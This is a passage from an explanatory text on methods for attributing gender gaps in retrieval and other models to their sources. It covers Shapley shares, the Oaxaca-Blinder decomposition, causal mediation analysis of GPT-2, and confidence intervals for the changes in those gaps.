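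The choice of comparison matters just as much. Yona and colleagues studied a program that classified faces by gender and was 22.9 percentage points more accurate for white men than for Black women. They attributed 22.1 points to the learning algorithm and the rest to the training images, of which only 21% showed women and 5% showed Black people. They calculated these shares by training the program on random subsets of the images and comparing it with a hypothetical, perfectly fair program. By their formula, the algorithm's share is the average accuracy gap across these subsets. Random subsets have, on average, the same imbalance as the full set, so the algorithm's large share doesn't show that balanced images would have made little difference.

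### When changing one source has no effect

In another invented example, the gap is 10 points. It stays at 10 if researchers only match the queries or only balance the training data, but falls to 0 if they do both. This happens when either source alone is enough to produce the whole gap. Testing each source separately would show no effect, yet each has a Shapley share of (0 + 10)/2 = 5 points.

A source with no effect on its own may therefore still contribute to the gap. Finding no effect from one source also doesn't show that another is the cause. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues attributed the gap that remained after erasure to the queries or the corpus, but they changed neither. To support that conclusion, they would have to change one of them and see the gap shrink. Likewise, the 5 unexplained points in the first example could come from the corpus, missing relevance judgments, the encoder,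 or query features that were not matched.

The closest precedent in search also assigns whatever is left over to one source. Kulshrestha, Zafar and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying Search Bias*, studied political bias in Twitter's results for 25 queries in December 2015, during the US primary campaign. They scored each tweet by its author's likely political leaning and defined

ranking bias = output bias − input bias

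Input bias is the average score of all tweets that match the query, and output bias uses the same formula as ARaB. The matching tweets leaned Democratic on average, and the ranking shifted this lean or reversed it for some queries.

Kulshrestha and colleagues could not see inside Twitter's ranker, so they attributed the entire difference in political mix to it. That difference shows that ranking changed the mix, but not that the ranker used tweets' politics to rank them. If it ranked popular tweets higher, and one party's supporters wrote more of them, the result would look the same.

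### The Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition

Researchers who can't change a source can still study its contribution statistically. The Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, which dates from 1973 and is common in research on pay gaps, splits a gap into the part that comes from differences in the groups' characteristics, such as work experience, and the part that remains between people with the same characteristics.

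For retrieval, x could be the number of words a query shares with its relevant passage. Researchers would fit the line quality = α + βx separately to queries about men (m) and women (f). With x̄ for a group's average,

gap = (x̄_m − x̄_f) β_f + [ (α_m − α_f) + x̄_m (β_m − β_f) ]

The first term is the explained part, and the bracket is the unexplained part. This version uses the women's slope β_f as the reference. An equally valid version uses β_m in the first term and x̄_f in the bracket.

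Suppose queries about men share 4 words on average and score 20 + 5x, where x is the number of shared words, while queries about women share 3 and score 21 + 3x. The average scores are 40 and 30, so the gap is 10 points.

| Reference group | Explained | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Queries about women | 3 | 7 |
| Queries about men | 5 | 5 |

One row gives the 3 points that queries about women would gain if they shared as many words as queries about men do, and the other gives the 5 points that queries about men would lose if they shared as few as queries about women do.

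*Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) shows that the choice of reference group can reverse the conclusion. In one set of intensive-care patients, the death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher for men. Differences in the patients' condition at admission explained 2.1 of these points with women as the reference, but −0.7 with men as the reference, although the negative figure was not statistically significant. Reversals were more common with more flexible models. The sign flipped in 27 of 139 sets of patients with linear regression and in 76 with a pre-trained neural network.

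Quintero and colleagues advise researchers to report both versions. They object to Shapley averages because averaging a positive and a negative figure hides the fact that they have opposite signs. The objection also applies to factorial designs. For example, effects of 4 and −2 points in different orders would average to 1 point. Researchers should therefore publish the gap for every combination alongside the shares.

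No published study appears to have applied the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition to retrieval. The unexplained part of such a decomposition would include everything the regression leaves out, such as differences in how completely annotators judged the passages, so it would not measure the encoder's bias.

### Causal mediation analysis

Training data affects rankings through the embeddings. Causal mediation analysis, which is designed for such chains of causes, separates the part of an effect that passes through an intermediate step, the mediator, from the part that does not.

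Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, used it to study gender bias in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. For the prompt "The nurse said that", they divided the probability of "he" as the next word by the probability of "she". The ratio was 0.14, and it rose to 13.1 when they replaced "nurse" with "man". They then defined three effects, each as a proportional change in this ratio:

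- The total effect is the change after replacing "nurse" with "man".
- The direct effect is the change after the same replacement if the mediator, such as one attention head, keeps its value from the "nurse" prompt.
- The indirect effect is the change if the prompt keeps "nurse" but the mediator takes its value from the "man" prompt.

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total only if the mediator and the rest of the network don't interact. In these experiments, the two effects nearly added up to the total when the mediators were attention heads. The sums of the individual heads' effects were also within about 11% of the effect of changing all heads together.

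Neurons, by contrast, had a much larger effect together than separately. In the small version of GPT-2, their separate indirect effects summed to 4.0, but changing all of them together had an effect of 112.3. Measuring bias as a ratio may explain part of this difference. If each of ten neurons multiplied the ratio by 1.6, each would have an effect of 0.6 and the sum would be 6, but together they would multiply the ratio by about 110, an effect of about 109. On a logarithmic scale, the same effects would add up exactly. Vig and colleagues report similar results with other measures, so the scale is probably not the whole explanation. Still, whether sources interact can depend on the scale researchers use to measure bias.

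Activation patching is a form of mediation analysis already used in retrieval. It measures an indirect effect through one component of the encoder. Chen and colleagues used it to study gender, but they explained swap differences between texts, and nobody appears to have used mediation analysis to divide a performance gap in retrieval among its sources.

Such a test would be fairly simple for bi-encoders, because their relevance score is the sum of a gender term and a remainder. Researchers could train one ranker on the original data and another on balanced data, then add the first ranker's remainder to the second's gender term. If the gap shrinks, part of the training data's effect passes through the gender directions. Adding the first ranker's gender term to the second's remainder would measure the direct effect. Both rankers would need to produce scores on a similar scale.

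### How certain the shares are

Two rankers trained on the same data can have different gaps by chance. If the gap has a standard deviation of 2 points across training runs, comparing one original ranker with one balanced ranker gives a standard error of about 2.8 points, so an apparent effect of 3 points could easily be chance. With 25 rankers of each kind, the standard error from training variation falls to about 0.6 points.

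Researchers can further reduce random variation in the measured difference by starting one original and one balanced ranker from the same pre-trained network and comparing them as a pair. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues retrained three of their encoders with five different orderings of the training text. On average, the starting network affected retrieval quality more than the ordering did, which suggests that pairing would help.

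More training runs don't compensate for a small set of queries. Alaofi, Ferro and colleagues (2025), in *Demographically-Inspired Query Variants Using an LLM*, had a language model rewrite queries in the style of different users, such as children and non-native speakers of English. The effect of style on the results varied strongly by topic, and the two test sets had only 53 and 76 topics. If gender gaps vary as much by topic, another sample of queries could assign quite different shares of the gap to each source.

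For a claim about a source, the important confidence interval is the one for the change in the gap. When researchers test the same queries before and after an intervention, they can compute each query's change in score. With s for the standard deviation of these changes and n for the number of queries in each group,

standard error of the change in the gap = √( s_f²/n_f + s_m²/n_m )

Suppose there are 200 queries about women and 200 about men, and balanced training reduces the gap from 10 points to 7. If scores have a standard deviation of 35 points and changes in score have one of 15, the 95% intervals are:

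| Quantity | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gap before | 10 | 3.1 to 16.9 |
| Gap after | 7 | 0.1 to 13.9 |
| Change in the gap | 3 | 0.1 to 5.9 |

The data provide some evidence of a change even though the intervals for the two gaps overlap almost entirely. Most of the uncertainty about each gap comes from differences between queries, and those differences are the same before and after the intervention. Conversely, a gap can be statistically significant before an intervention and not after it, even if the change is well within the range of chance.

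This pairing works for balanced training and erasure, but only partly for matched queries, because matching changes the set of queries. Researchers can instead use the bootstrap. They draw queries at random with replacement, repeat the matching, recompute the gap for every combination and recalculate the shares. After a thousand repetitions, the spread of the results shows how uncertain each share is. Researchers should also draw the trained rankers at random, so that the spread includes random variation from training.

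A regression can also account for random variation between queries and between training runs. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) uses a mixed-effects model instead of ordinary ANOVA because its datasets have unequal numbers of queries and scores from the same dataset are not independent. For a gender gap, such a model could include the query's gender, the type of training data and their interaction, with random effects for queries and training runs. The interaction coefficient would estimate how much the gap changes with the type of training data.

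Published shares can be very uncertain. Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, used Shapley values to explain why a program that marks lesions in brain scans did worse when tested against a different annotator's labels. Differences in annotation accounted for 7.4% ± 8.9%, and differences in the images for 1.6% ± 7.1%. Annotation had the larger average, but the results varied so much that the images could easily account for more in another comparison.
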